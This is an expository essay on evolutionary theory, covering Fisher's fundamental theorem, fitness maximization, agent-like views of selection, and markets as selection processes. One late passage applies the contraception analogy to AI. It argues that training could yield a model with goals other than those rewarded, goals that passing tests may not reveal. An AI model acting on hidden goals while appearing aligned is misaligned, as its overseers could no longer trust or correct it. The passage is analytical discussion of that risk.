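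If a cooperator still left 2.7 offspring and a defector 4.6, the new mean would be about 3.00, because more of the population now belongs to the fitter type. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so a cooperator leaves about 2.52 offspring and a defector about 4.36.

| | Share of cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
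| New shares, with each type's fitness held fixed | 84% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| New shares, with the fitness each type actually has | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |

With fitness held fixed, the mean rises by about 0.11. In fact it falls by about 0.07.

The Price equation accounts for both figures. The variance in fitness is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (4.6 - 2.7)^2 = 0.3249$, and dividing it by mean fitness gives a selection term of 0.1124. The transmission term is $-0.1869$ because the offspring of defectors and cooperators are the same type as their parents but leave fewer offspring than their parents did. The two terms add up to $-0.0745$.

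The decline continues as long as any cooperators remain. If $x$ is their share, mean fitness is $1 + 3x - x^2$, which falls whenever $x$ falls. After eight generations, fewer than 1% of the population cooperate and mean fitness is about 1.02, even though the selection term is positive in each of those generations.

### What Fisher meant

Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that readers had misunderstood which change Fisher was describing. He blamed Fisher for this, calling one page of Fisher's book the most confusing published scientific writing he knew of. Price thought Fisher meant only the part of the change that Fisher ascribed to natural selection, which is the 0.11 in the example. Fisher attributed the rest to changes in the environment. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, brought this reading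 into mainstream population genetics. On this reading, the theorem is exactly true and applies as widely as Fisher claimed.

Sexual species need one more idea, because children inherit genes in new combinations. The average effect of an allele is roughly how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, if it carried one more copy. Geneticists find it by fitting a straight line to fitness against the number of copies. The part of the variance in fitness that the line accounts for is the additive genetic variance, $\sigma_A^2$. In the version for separate generations that Birch gives, the theorem is

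$$\Delta_F \overline{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\overline{W}}$$

The left-hand side of the theorem is the change in mean fitness that would occur if allele frequencies changed as they really do but the alleles' average effects stayed the same. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) states the theorem in the same way. Cooperators and defectors breed true, so all of their variance is additive. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, people's fitness varies a good deal, but both alleles do equally well on average. The additive variance is therefore zero, and the theorem correctly gives no change due to selection.

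Fisher used "environment" unusually broadly, to include not only climate, crowding and other species but also the rest of the gene pool, since he regarded a change in the proportions of genes as a change in the surroundings of each member of the species. In the example, nothing outside the population changes, and the environment gets worse only because it contains more defectors.

Price concluded that selection always acts to fit a species to "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". He added that mean fitness is about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. He was disappointed and hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard.

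Fisher himself did not expect mean fitness to keep rising. A species that kept growing would overrun the world, and one that kept shrinking would die out, so a species' average growth rate over long periods has to stay close to zero. He objected to Wright's landscape partly because it represented selection as governed by the average condition of the species, when selection acts on individuals.

The division into two parts can be useful even though it doesn't predict the total. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, apply it to the many bird species in which females that lay more eggs have higher fitness and the number of eggs is partly heritable, yet the average number doesn't increase. A model by Fred Cooke and colleagues suggests why. Suppose more aggressive birds win larger territories and can therefore raise larger clutches. Selection favours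 aggression, but the total area is limited, so if every bird becomes twice as aggressive, each has the same amount of land as before. The gain from selection and the loss from more aggressive neighbours cancel exactly. Someone who measured only the advantage of the aggressive birds would wrongly predict larger clutches.

### How much of the change to credit to selection

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, acknowledges in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) that most later writers shared Price's disappointment, but he thinks they missed the point. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), he divides the total change in mean fitness into three parts and argues that only Fisher's part is due to selection.

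One of the parts Grafen excludes comes from the way genes combine. Suppose again that everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle allele. All have the same fitness, so selection has nothing to act on. But after random mating, half the children have one copy, a quarter have two and a quarter have none, and mean fitness drops from 1 to about 0.78. Grafen is surely right that selection didn't cause this drop.

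Grafen also excludes any change in a genotype's fitness between this generation and the next, such as the fall from 4.6 to 4.36 for defectors. Selection has already acted by the time such a change takes effect, and Darwin's central point was that selection works without foresight. He therefore regards the theorem as the mathematical version of Darwin's claim that selection is an improving process. He defers the question of whether selection maximizes fitness.

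Birch replies that selection often causes the very changes this accounting leaves out. In the case of the cooperators, selection makes defectors more common, and defectors leave fewer offspring as a result. Samir Okasha had suggested describing Fisher's quantity as the change due to selection acting in a constant environment. But if the environment includes the mix of genes, selection usually changes the environment just by acting. Birch thinks the suggestion only restates what biologists already knew, that mean fitness rises when genes don't interact and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is.

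Grafen and Birch could agree on every number in the table. Grafen's division is useful for identifying which differences selection is responding to now. But whether selection tends to raise mean fitness depends on all its effects, so Birch has the stronger argument on that question. Although the absence of foresight explains why selection can lower mean fitness generation after generation, those losses should still be counted.

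### Four maximization principles

Biologists who speak of maximizing fitness may mean the population's average or each organism's own fitness. They may also mean that fitness is at a maximum when evolution comes to rest, or only that evolution moves in that direction. Birch combines these distinctions into four principles:

| Principle | Claim | What defeats or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Interacting genes, frequency dependence, stable fitness minima |
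| MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness | Interacting genes, frequency dependence |
| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | Heterozygote advantage, unless only long-run equilibria count as stable |
| MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has that phenotype | Heterozygote advantage, evolutionary cycles |

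A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour. Heterozygote advantage means that individuals with two different alleles of a gene are the fittest, as with the sickle-cell allele.

Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization* that none of the four principles implies any of the others. Two of the examples above illustrate this. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, but most people don't have the fittest phenotype. In a population of defectors, each individual does as well as it can, since a lone cooperator would get nothing, but mean fitness is 1, the lowest possible for any mix of the two types.

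The classic case against both claims about mean fitness is a model that Patrick Moran published in 1964, in which fitness depends on two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists the model's three negative results. First, mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, so it cannot be plotted as a single surface over them. Second, a population can reach equilibrium away from any peak in mean fitness. Third, mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next. These results hold even though the fitness of each genotype stays constant.

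A model simpler than Moran's shows how mean fitness can fall. In this model, a sexual organism has one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab leave two offspring on average, while the mixed combinations Ab and aB leave one. At first half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 2. Half of all matings are between the two kinds, and half the offspring of those matings are mixed, so a quarter of the next generation is mixed and mean fitness falls to 1.75. Selection now works against the mixed types, but mating produces new ones faster than selection removes them. They make up about 32% of the following generation, and mean fitness falls again, to about 1.68.

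Frequency dependence, in which a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, is an even bigger problem for the claim that selection maximizes mean fitness. It is also common. Bourrat cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected it to arise from disease, predation, the use of resources and differences in behaviour. Maynard Smith's best-known example is a game between "hawks", which fight over food, and "doves", which share it or retreat. Suppose the food is worth two offspring. Two doves get one each, and a hawk takes both from a dove. Two hawks fight, and on average each wins food worth one offspring but loses two through injuries, a net loss of one. In a population of doves, hawks do better than doves, so they spread until they make up half the population. At that point both types gain an average of half an offspring, down from one when all the animals were doves, and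 neither type can spread further.

A population can even settle at a fitness minimum. Suppose medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful and a bird species evolves medium-sized beaks to eat them. Once all the birds compete for the same seeds, those with slightly smaller or larger beaks may do better. Selection has then led the population to a beak size that is less fit than the sizes on either side. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may then split in two. Birch stresses that this is worse for MAX-A than getting stuck on a minor peak, because the population is not on a peak at all.

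### Organisms that do the best they can

Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in studying organisms as if they were agents. Biologists who do this without also treating selection as an agent need something like MAX-C, the claim that at equilibrium each organism is doing the best it can for itself. The cases where selection fails to maximize mean fitness therefore matter little to them.

The exact version of this idea in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. A population of defectors is in this state, and so is the mixture of hawks and doves. At a Nash equilibrium each organism maximizes its fitness given what the others do, but all of them might be much fitter if they changed together.

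The sickle-cell gene is a problem even for this weaker claim, since the equilibrium includes people who would be fitter with a different phenotype. Peter Hammerstein answers with what he calls the streetcar theory of evolution, in which an evolving population, like a streetcar, makes several temporary stops before it reaches the last one. The details of inheritance determine where the temporary stops are. In time, though, a mutation may move the population on, for example by protecting against malaria without causing anaemia in anyone. Hammerstein argues that only a Nash equilibrium can be the last stop.

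MAX-C holds under the theory because only last stops count as stable, but a population may never reach one. The right mutation has to occur and spread before conditions change. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who reached similar results, warn that a population in a newly colonized habitat will probably be near a temporary stop. In the sickle-cell case, if malaria disappeared first, selection would change direction before the population reached its last stop.

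Grafen has tried to avoid assumptions about the long run. His Formal Darwinism project aims to prove a general connection between changes in gene frequencies, which he describes with the Price equation, and optimal choice, which he describes with mathematics that economists use for rational decisions. An organism's "options" are the phenotypes it might have had, and the best is the one with the highest expected fitness relative to the population's average.

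Grafen connects the two with a pair of technical ideas. There is scope for selection if selection would change the average of some possible heritable score. The score can be hypothetical, so any difference in fitness is enough. There is potential for positive selection if some available phenotype would spread if it were present. He then proves four links:

1. If every organism has the best phenotype, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
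2. If all fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and the frequency of each gene changes according to its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best phenotype.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C, because a population with neither scope nor potential for selection may not be at a stable equilibrium. If everyone has one copy of the sickle allele, everyone has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential, yet the next generation is quite different. A population can also be at equilibrium when both are present. At the real sickle-cell equilibrium, there is scope because people differ in fitness, and potential because selection would favour a phenotype with protection against malaria, but the allele frequencies do not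 change. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases and admits that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

Grafen can't use Hammerstein's answer either, because it relies on new mutations to move a population away from a temporary equilibrium, and Grafen's proofs assume that there is no mutation. His original proofs also exclude social interactions and frequency dependence. He later extended them to social behaviour by replacing an organism's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on the reproduction of relatives. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggest handling frequency dependence by treating the current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment, but then the best phenotype may change from one generation to the next.

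The links don't establish MAX-D either, the claim that selection moves populations towards such optima, because they also hold when a population cycles, with each type displacing another as in rock-paper-scissors. In such a cycle, every step favours a gene that is doing better at that moment, but the sequence produces no lasting improvement.

### Looking at many populations at once

Bourrat objects that if selection doesn't reliably produce improvement, the existence of structures like eyes and wings looks mysterious. They are plainly well suited to what they do, and biologists have no good explanation for them besides natural selection.

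Bourrat's solution starts from Fisher's theorem, which implies that mean fitness can fall only if the fitness contributions of genes change from one generation to the next. Within a single local population they often do, because its members keep changing one another's surroundings. Bourrat therefore considers a "global" population made up of very many local ones, which may belong to different species. A gene's average effect across all the conditions in which it occurs should hardly change when one local population does. The environmental term in Fisher's division is then close to zero, and mean fitness rises.

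Bourrat illustrates this with harmless butterflies that resemble poisonous ones. As mimicry spreads within a population, predators learn less to avoid the mimics, so the advantage shrinks. Across many species and places, though, being able to mimic is generally better than not. Biologists who call mimicry an adaptation usually mean this general advantage, and they often test such claims by comparing species. Bourrat accepts that his measure of fitness is usually unknown and can't be used to predict what a particular local population will do.

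The proposal works only if the local populations don't all change in the same direction. Suppose cooperators and defectors live in many separate populations, with every mix from all cooperators to all defectors equally common. Averaged over these mixes, a cooperator's fitness is 1.5 and a defector's is 3. If these averages stayed constant, mean fitness would approach 3 as defectors took over. But defectors do better in every population, so they take over everywhere, and mean fitness falls to 1. Bourrat's argument helps explain the spread of traits like good eyesight, whose benefits don't mostly come from making others of the same kind worse off, but it doesn't show that selection in general raises mean fitness.

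### When evolution does optimize fitness

Okasha reaches much the same conclusion as Birch. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his book on agents and goals, he accepts that selection climbs hills under particular conditions, but argues that even then it doesn't usually take the steepest route. He therefore thinks comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading. In his view, Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimizes and doesn't show that selection has an intrinsic tendency to produce adaptation.

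"Evolution optimizes fitness" is true of mean fitness when each type breeds true and has a fixed fitness, and in the simple sexual case that Wright's formula covers. Even then, selection can work only with existing variants, and the population may not reach the highest peak. The claim is also true of individual organisms in a population at long-run equilibrium, in the sense that each does the best it can given what the others do. Reaching that equilibrium requires suitable mutations and conditions that last long enough for them to spread. Without any assumption of constant fitness, Fisher's theorem guarantees only that changes in gene frequency would raise mean fitness if the average effects of the genes stayed the same. Mean fitness could still fall in every generation.

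Birch suggests that biologists stop looking for a universal principle and ask when particular kinds of maximization occur. We know some traits come close to the best that was feasible. If that happens only under special conditions, such a trait is evidence that those conditions once held. For example, its benefits may not have depended much on how common it was, or the environment may have stayed the same for a long time. Biologists can then test these conclusions against what else they know about the species. This inference is safer than assuming that a trait must be optimal because selection produced it.

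## Where a selection process and a choosing agent behave differently

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which one an animal would choose if it could. Elliott Sober named this shortcut the heuristic of personification in "Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution" (1998). In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) state it as the claim that natural selection will favour a trait if and only if a rational individual seeking to maximize its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives.

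We can often predict which traits selection will favour by asking what an animal that wanted offspring would choose. In a cold climate, such an animal would choose thicker fur, and selection favours thicker fur too. But it is a strong claim that a trait spreads if and only if such an animal would choose it. One trait that spreads although no such animal would choose it is enough to refute the claim.

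### Helping a partner

Sober's best-known counterexample is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an animal that helps its partner has one fewer offspring, and the partner has three more. An individual that wants offspring will refuse to help, whatever its partner does. If partners meet at random, selection also favors refusing.

Now suppose that helpers and non-helpers are equally common but tend to meet their own type, perhaps because relatives live near each other. Three quarters of the helpers have a helper as partner, but only a quarter of the non-helpers do. Helpers gain $0.75 \times 3 - 1 = 1.25$ offspring on average, and non-helpers gain $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$. Helping spreads, although the rational individual would have refused to help. That individual compares helping and not helping the same partner, whereas selection depends on the average results of two groups that have different partners.

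Sober noted that this objection assumes a rational agent always takes an option that is better whatever anyone else does. Some decision theorists reject that rule because an agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. An animal that reasoned "helpers mostly meet helpers, so if I help, my partner probably will too" would expect 1.25 from helping and 0.75 from refusing, so it would help. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is good reasoning or wishful thinking.

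Okasha and Martens keep the ordinary rule and change the agent's goal. They define $r$ as the chance that a helper's partner is a helper minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one. Here $r = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. By Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the partner and $c$ is the cost to the helper. In the example, $0.5 \times 3$ is more than 1. An agent whose goal was a version of inclusive fitness, counting each of its partner's offspring as half of one of its own, would therefore help.

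This makes the heuristic work in the simple case, but Okasha and Martens point out that another goal fits equally well. An agent could care only about its own offspring, but give equal weight to what it would get if its partner copied its choice and what it would get given the partner's actual choice. This agent would also prefer helping, by exactly the same margin. So we cannot tell from the spread of helping whether to describe the animals as generous to relatives or as selfish with an odd expectation about their partners' choices.

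The two goals lead to different behavior when benefits don't simply add up. Suppose that when two helpers meet, each gets 0.8 fewer offspring than before, perhaps because they duplicate some of the work. If $r$ stays at 0.5, the population settles with helpers at 25%, where both types do equally well. Two agents who each counted the other's offspring at half value would settle on helping about 42% of the time. Two agents with the odd expectation would help 25% of the time, matching the population, though few people would have thought of that goal beforehand. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, examines how far such results extend to other kinds of interaction and thinks it unlikely that there is one general function that individuals maximize.

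The heuristic can therefore still work in Sober's example. But to choose the right goal for the imaginary agent, a biologist may first have to work out what selection will do, and would then no longer need the agent to predict it.

### Gains that come later

Sober also used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Rational players who know the number of rounds have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, because no round follows it. Since both will defect in the tenth round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. They defect throughout and get 10 each.

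Selection can spread a strategy that rational players would reject. Suppose some members of a population always defect, while others play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Even if partners meet at random, tit for tat has the higher average payoff once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%, and it then takes over.

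But cooperation may not last. Against tit for tat, a mutant that defects only in the last round gets 32 instead of 30, so it spreads. Once the whole population does this, each member gets 28, and a mutant that defects in the last two rounds gets 30. Selection can thus remove cooperation one round at a time, in the same order as the rational players' argument, but each step requires a new mutant that immediately does better than the others.

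Selection gets stuck when the first steps are harmful, as with the bacteria that needed two mutations at once. Yudkowsky gives the human eye as an example in *An Alien God* (2007). The light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina, and the nerves leave from the front and pass back through it, which creates a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas that face the right way. An engineer would turn the human retina around and rewire the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only half the change would be blind.

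Suppose one animal in a thousand had a half-corrected retina and left half as many offspring as the others. After ten generations, about one animal in a million would have it. In most populations, it would then have disappeared, along with any chance to complete the correction. Someone who treated evolution as an engineer would wrongly predict that it had corrected the human retina long ago.

Selection can still produce animals that give up something now for a later benefit. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter because squirrels that did so in earlier years left more descendants. A type can also decline for some generations and recover if a benefit arrives before the type dies out, but the future benefit does not help the type survive until then.

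### Foxes and rabbits

Foxes seem well designed for catching rabbits, and rabbits for escaping foxes. Yudkowsky says he would not design a toaster with one part to get electricity to the coils and another to stop it. If foxes and rabbits both become faster, about as many rabbits may escape as before, but both species now use more of their food for muscle. A single designer who wanted fast foxes and surviving rabbits could have avoided this extra use of food.

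*An Alien God* explains the conflict by saying that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits, but no process combines the two results. For the same reason, one species does not evolve traits just to benefit another. Warning humans could explain a rattlesnake's rattle only if snakes that gave the warning left more descendants, for example because people then avoided stepping on them. The biologist George Williams observed that many people instead think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of humans.

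One could repair the agent picture by imagining a separate agent for each population. We would expect a fox agent and a rabbit agent with opposed goals to end up in an arms race. This is a reasonable way to think about foxes and rabbits, but it means that "evolution" in "evolution wants faster animals" doesn't refer to a single agent. A species would also need several agents whenever its genes are selected for conflicting effects, as with the mitochondrial genes that stop plants from making pollen.

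Even picturing selection as an agent with its own population to look after is misleading in one respect, because people can bargain with an agent but not with selection. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They won't reproduce again, so a painless death would not reduce the spread of their genes. A person who was in charge of elephants and cared only about reproduction should be easy to persuade to allow this kindness. With selection, as Yudkowsky puts it, "there's no one to argue with". A gene for a painless death in old age would spread only if it made its carriers or their relatives leave more descendants, or by luck.

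### One coin for everybody

The economist Arthur Robson found that selection can favour a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual who takes it. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) distinguishes risks that strike individuals separately, which economists call idiosyncratic, from risks that strike everyone together, which they call aggregate. Being caught by a predator is usually an idiosyncratic risk, while a harsh winter is an aggregate one.

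In his review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Birch explains the result with two lotteries. Animals of type A have either 9 offspring or 1, with equal probability, and a single coin flip decides for all of them each generation. Animals of type B have either 8 or 1, also with equal probability, but each has its own coin flip. An animal that could choose should prefer lottery A, since the bad result is equally likely and the good result is better, giving an expected 5 offspring instead of 4.5.

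In a large population, the B animals' luck averages out, so their numbers grow by a factor of about 4.5 every generation. The A animals' numbers grow by a factor of 9 in good generations and stay the same in bad ones. Over one good and one bad generation, they grow by a factor of $9 \times 1 = 9$, the same as tripling twice. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$, measures long-run growth because each generation multiplies the result of the last. After ten generations, five good and five bad, one A animal would have 59,049 descendants and one B animal about 3.4 million.

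The expected number of A animals is still higher, at $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. But a few very lucky runs account for much of that average. Type A is ahead after ten generations only if at least seven of them were good, which happens about 17% of the time. After a hundred generations, its chance of being ahead is about one in ten thousand. If these are the only two types, selection favours B.

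The heuristic of personification therefore fails if the imaginary agent wants as many offspring as possible. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, discusses a reply by Philip Curry, who draws on work by Alan Grafen. Curry replies that the agent should want a large number of offspring relative to the population's average. Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B. In a good generation for A, the average is 6.75, so type A animals have 1.33 times the average and type B animals have 0.67 times. In a bad one, the average is 2.75, so type A animals have 0.36 times the average and type B animals have 1.64 times. Over both cases, A's expected relative number is about 0.85 and B's is 1.15, so an agent with this goal would choose B.

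The repair works less well when B is already common. If nearly everyone is B, the average is always about 4.5, so a rare A animal has an expected relative number of $5/4.5$, or 1.11. The agent should now switch to A, although A would still be almost certain to lose to B in the long run. This happens because neither type is the best possible. Animals that took lottery A one time in seven, each deciding independently, would grow by a factor of about 5.14 in good generations and 4 in bad ones. Their geometric mean is 4.54, slightly higher than B's. In a population of such animals, the two lotteries give the same expected relative number, so an agent would have no reason to prefer either. Biologists call this kind of mixture bet-hedging.

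Okasha accepts that the repair works in theory but doubts that selection could often produce animals with this goal. To pursue it, an animal would have to track how many offspring everyone else was having. Selection may at best produce animals that care about their own offspring, or about things like food and sex that usually lead to offspring.

Robson's result also depends on how a population breeds. In the example, all the animals reproduce at the same time and then die. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, describe a finding by Robatto and Szentes about populations that grow continuously. If newborns can breed immediately, and good and bad years change only the population's growth rate, long-run growth depends on the average rate. If 9, 1 and 4.5 were growth rates of that kind, A would grow faster, because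 its average is 5. The disadvantage of aggregate risk can reappear if animals take time to mature, as most do.

Robson and Samuelson suggest that this kind of selection might explain why people worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving and diet. Risks we can't control tend to strike many people together, so a lack of control may serve as a sign of aggregate risk. Birch finds the idea tantalizing but says it needs experimental evidence.

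### Differences lost in chance

An agent that knows one option is 0.1% better than another will choose the better one. Selection often fails to favor a variant with so small an advantage, because the number of offspring an animal leaves depends partly on luck. In a large population much of this luck averages out, but in a small one it can noticeably change the mix of types from one generation to the next, an effect called genetic drift.

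The smallest difference selection can respond to depends on the effective population size, $N_e$. This is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one if every member had the same chance of becoming a parent. It is usually smaller than the number of animals alive. For example, if a few males father most of the young, chance events that affect those males have a larger effect on the next generation.

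Suppose two types are equally common and one has a small advantage $s$, where $s = 0.01$ means 1% more offspring. Selection raises that type's share by roughly $s/4$ per generation. Drift is as likely to lower the share as to raise it, but its effects accumulate, and after about $N_e$ generations they are large enough to eliminate one of the types. In that time, selection alone would raise the better type's share by about $N_e s/4$. If $s$ is much smaller than $1/N_e$, this increase is small and the outcome is mostly due to chance.

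A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that a single new mutant's descendants eventually take over the whole population. For organisms that breed true, it is approximately

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2N_e s}}$$

where the population contains $N_e$ individuals. If the mutation makes no difference to fitness, the chance is simply $1/N_e$, since every individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. The formula gives these results:

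| Effective population size | Mutant with a 1% advantage | Mutant with no advantage | Mutant with a 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

In a population of 10, a harmful mutation is nearly as likely to take over as a helpful one. In a population of 1,000, the helpful mutation is about twenty times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful one has almost no chance. Even then, the helpful mutation disappears 98% of the time, usually because its first few carriers happen to leave no offspring. An agent that discovered an improvement would be unlikely to discard it that often. Helpful mutations still take over in large populations mainly because the same mutation arises repeatedly.

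Treating selection as a choosing agent is especially misleading in small populations. An agent would keep small improvements and remove small defects, but small populations lose many of the improvements and slowly accumulate the defects. A biologist who finds a slightly harmful trait in a species that has long lived on one small island doesn't need to look for a hidden benefit. The same caution applies to other selection processes with few competitors, such as a market of five firms that differ slightly in efficiency, where the survivor may just have been lucky.

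### Whether the products of selection inherit its target

Even where selection has consistently favoured reproduction, the organisms it produces may not aim at reproduction. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation here is a trait that spread because it helped earlier organisms reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation by doing what the trait disposes it to do, whether or not that still helps it reproduce.

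The two descriptions match as long as conditions stay the same. If sweet food was scarce and useful to people's ancestors, someone who likes sweetness and someone who calculates what will lead to the most descendants will both eat ripe fruit. Once shops sell cheap sweets, the person who calculates stops when more sugar would do harm, but the person who likes sweetness often keeps eating.

Contraception is the clearest example. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that people have no instinctive revulsion against condoms and that they get pleasure from sex whether or not it can lead to children. People who pursued only inclusive fitness would have sex only to reproduce, without birth control. They would also give up sweets as soon as eating them reduced their fitness. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net burden on the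 family.

Contraception can serve fitness, because parents with fewer children can do more for each. This may explain why some people space their births, but it cannot explain why people who could afford to raise children choose to have none, unless they help their relatives have many more. A simpler explanation is that people want sex, affection, comfort and status, and use contraception to have sex without an unwanted pregnancy.

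Yudkowsky offers two explanations for why evolution did not give people the single goal of fitness. One is that for most of the history of life, no brain could have used that goal. Biologists worked out the abstract idea of inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and an animal can't foresee that eating fat today will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Brains therefore evolved to find certain things rewarding in themselves, such as fatty food, because those things had usually led to reproduction. The other is that when human ancestors became able to plan, evolution could not rebuild their motives from the beginning. Using their new abilities to get the rewards they already liked was a much smaller change. As a result, one criterion broke into many separate desires, including curiosity, friendship and music, which Yudkowsky calls "godshatter."

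He allows that a creature whose only goal is fitness is possible in principle, and suggests that a billion more years of selection might produce such creatures. It would not need a separate desire for food, since it would know that it must eat to reproduce. If a heritable wish for children makes people have more of them, contraception will itself favour that wish over time. So the example shows that people's conditions have changed faster than their motives, not that selection could never produce the motive.

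Okasha's point about relative fitness supports the first of Yudkowsky's explanations. Selection can only produce animals that respond to things they can detect, whatever it favours. But we can't predict from either argument which substitutes for fitness an animal will end up with. A desire for food and a desire for sweetness would both have helped, but they lead to different behaviour in a sweet shop.

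Writers on AI risk have argued that because evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, training a neural network might likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization* offered this comparison only as a loose analogy, but Yudkowsky and Soares continue to rely on it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement.

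The human case is strong evidence that a planner can end up with a different goal from the one its origins favoured, because this happened to humans. It is much weaker evidence that such a mismatch is likely in AI. Humans are the only species that came to understand the process that produced them, and one case can't show how often the mismatch occurs.

Yudkowsky's two explanations also apply unevenly to AI. The explanation that early brains could not represent inclusive fitness applies less well, because a language model can represent a written description of what its developers want. That removes one obstacle, though possibly not the more important one, since people who understand inclusive fitness still use contraception. The other explanation applies better. Training usually changes a network in small steps, each of which improves its score at the time, so a network that learns to plan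 may use that ability to serve tendencies it already has.

Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead. They can put a model in new situations, see whether it still does what they intended, and change the training if it doesn't. Evolution had no way to test early humans with contraceptives. How much this helps developers depends on whether tests can reveal a system's goals. As with Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse, the same behaviour can fit several goals, so a model that passes every test may still act differently in a situation nobody thought to test.

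Other work applies evolutionary theory to AI without relying on the human example. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats AI systems that design their successors as a population in which some types leave more successors than others. This model concerns which systems become common, whereas the lesson from contraception concerns what training puts into one system. Someone who rejects the comparison between evolution and training can therefore still expect selection among AI systems, including the kind that some writers fear will make them selfish.

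## Whether markets have goals

A market's participants can have goals without the market having any. A market may still look like a better candidate for having goals than a population of bacteria, because the people who run companies plan ahead. Economists began to separate participants' goals from the market's in the 1950s, when some argued that we can predict a good deal about an industry without knowing what its members are trying to do.

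### Profits without a plan

Armen Alchian wrote *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) in response to a dispute over whether businessmen really maximize profits. He thought that telling them to do so was meaningless when the future is uncertain, because each choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. If one investment has a higher average return and another has less risk of a large loss, neither is "the maximum". Afterwards, though, each firm has made a profit or a loss, and those that made profits survive while the others disappear, whatever their reasoning was. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

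In his best-known example, thousands of travellers drive out of Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, though none of the travellers could. If the stations move to another road, some of the cars stranded there will start moving again, and the pattern of traffic will change although nobody has changed route.

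An economist can predict the effect of higher wages even if every employer says he never adjusts his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will use less labour. This prediction is about the mix of firms, so it may be true even if no single firm changes.

Alchian also warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck, as genes sometimes do in small populations. We can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

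Alchian thought businessmen copy what successful firms seem to have in common, rather than behaving at random, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. He called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. When the economist Edith Penrose criticized the analogy, he replied that his theory didn't depend on it, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008).

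In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) thought that selection helped to justify treating firms as if they maximized profits. To critics who said that businessmen don't behave this way, he answered that this hardly mattered unless another theory predicted better. Alchian had claimed less, since a firm that beats its rivals may still be far from the best it could do.

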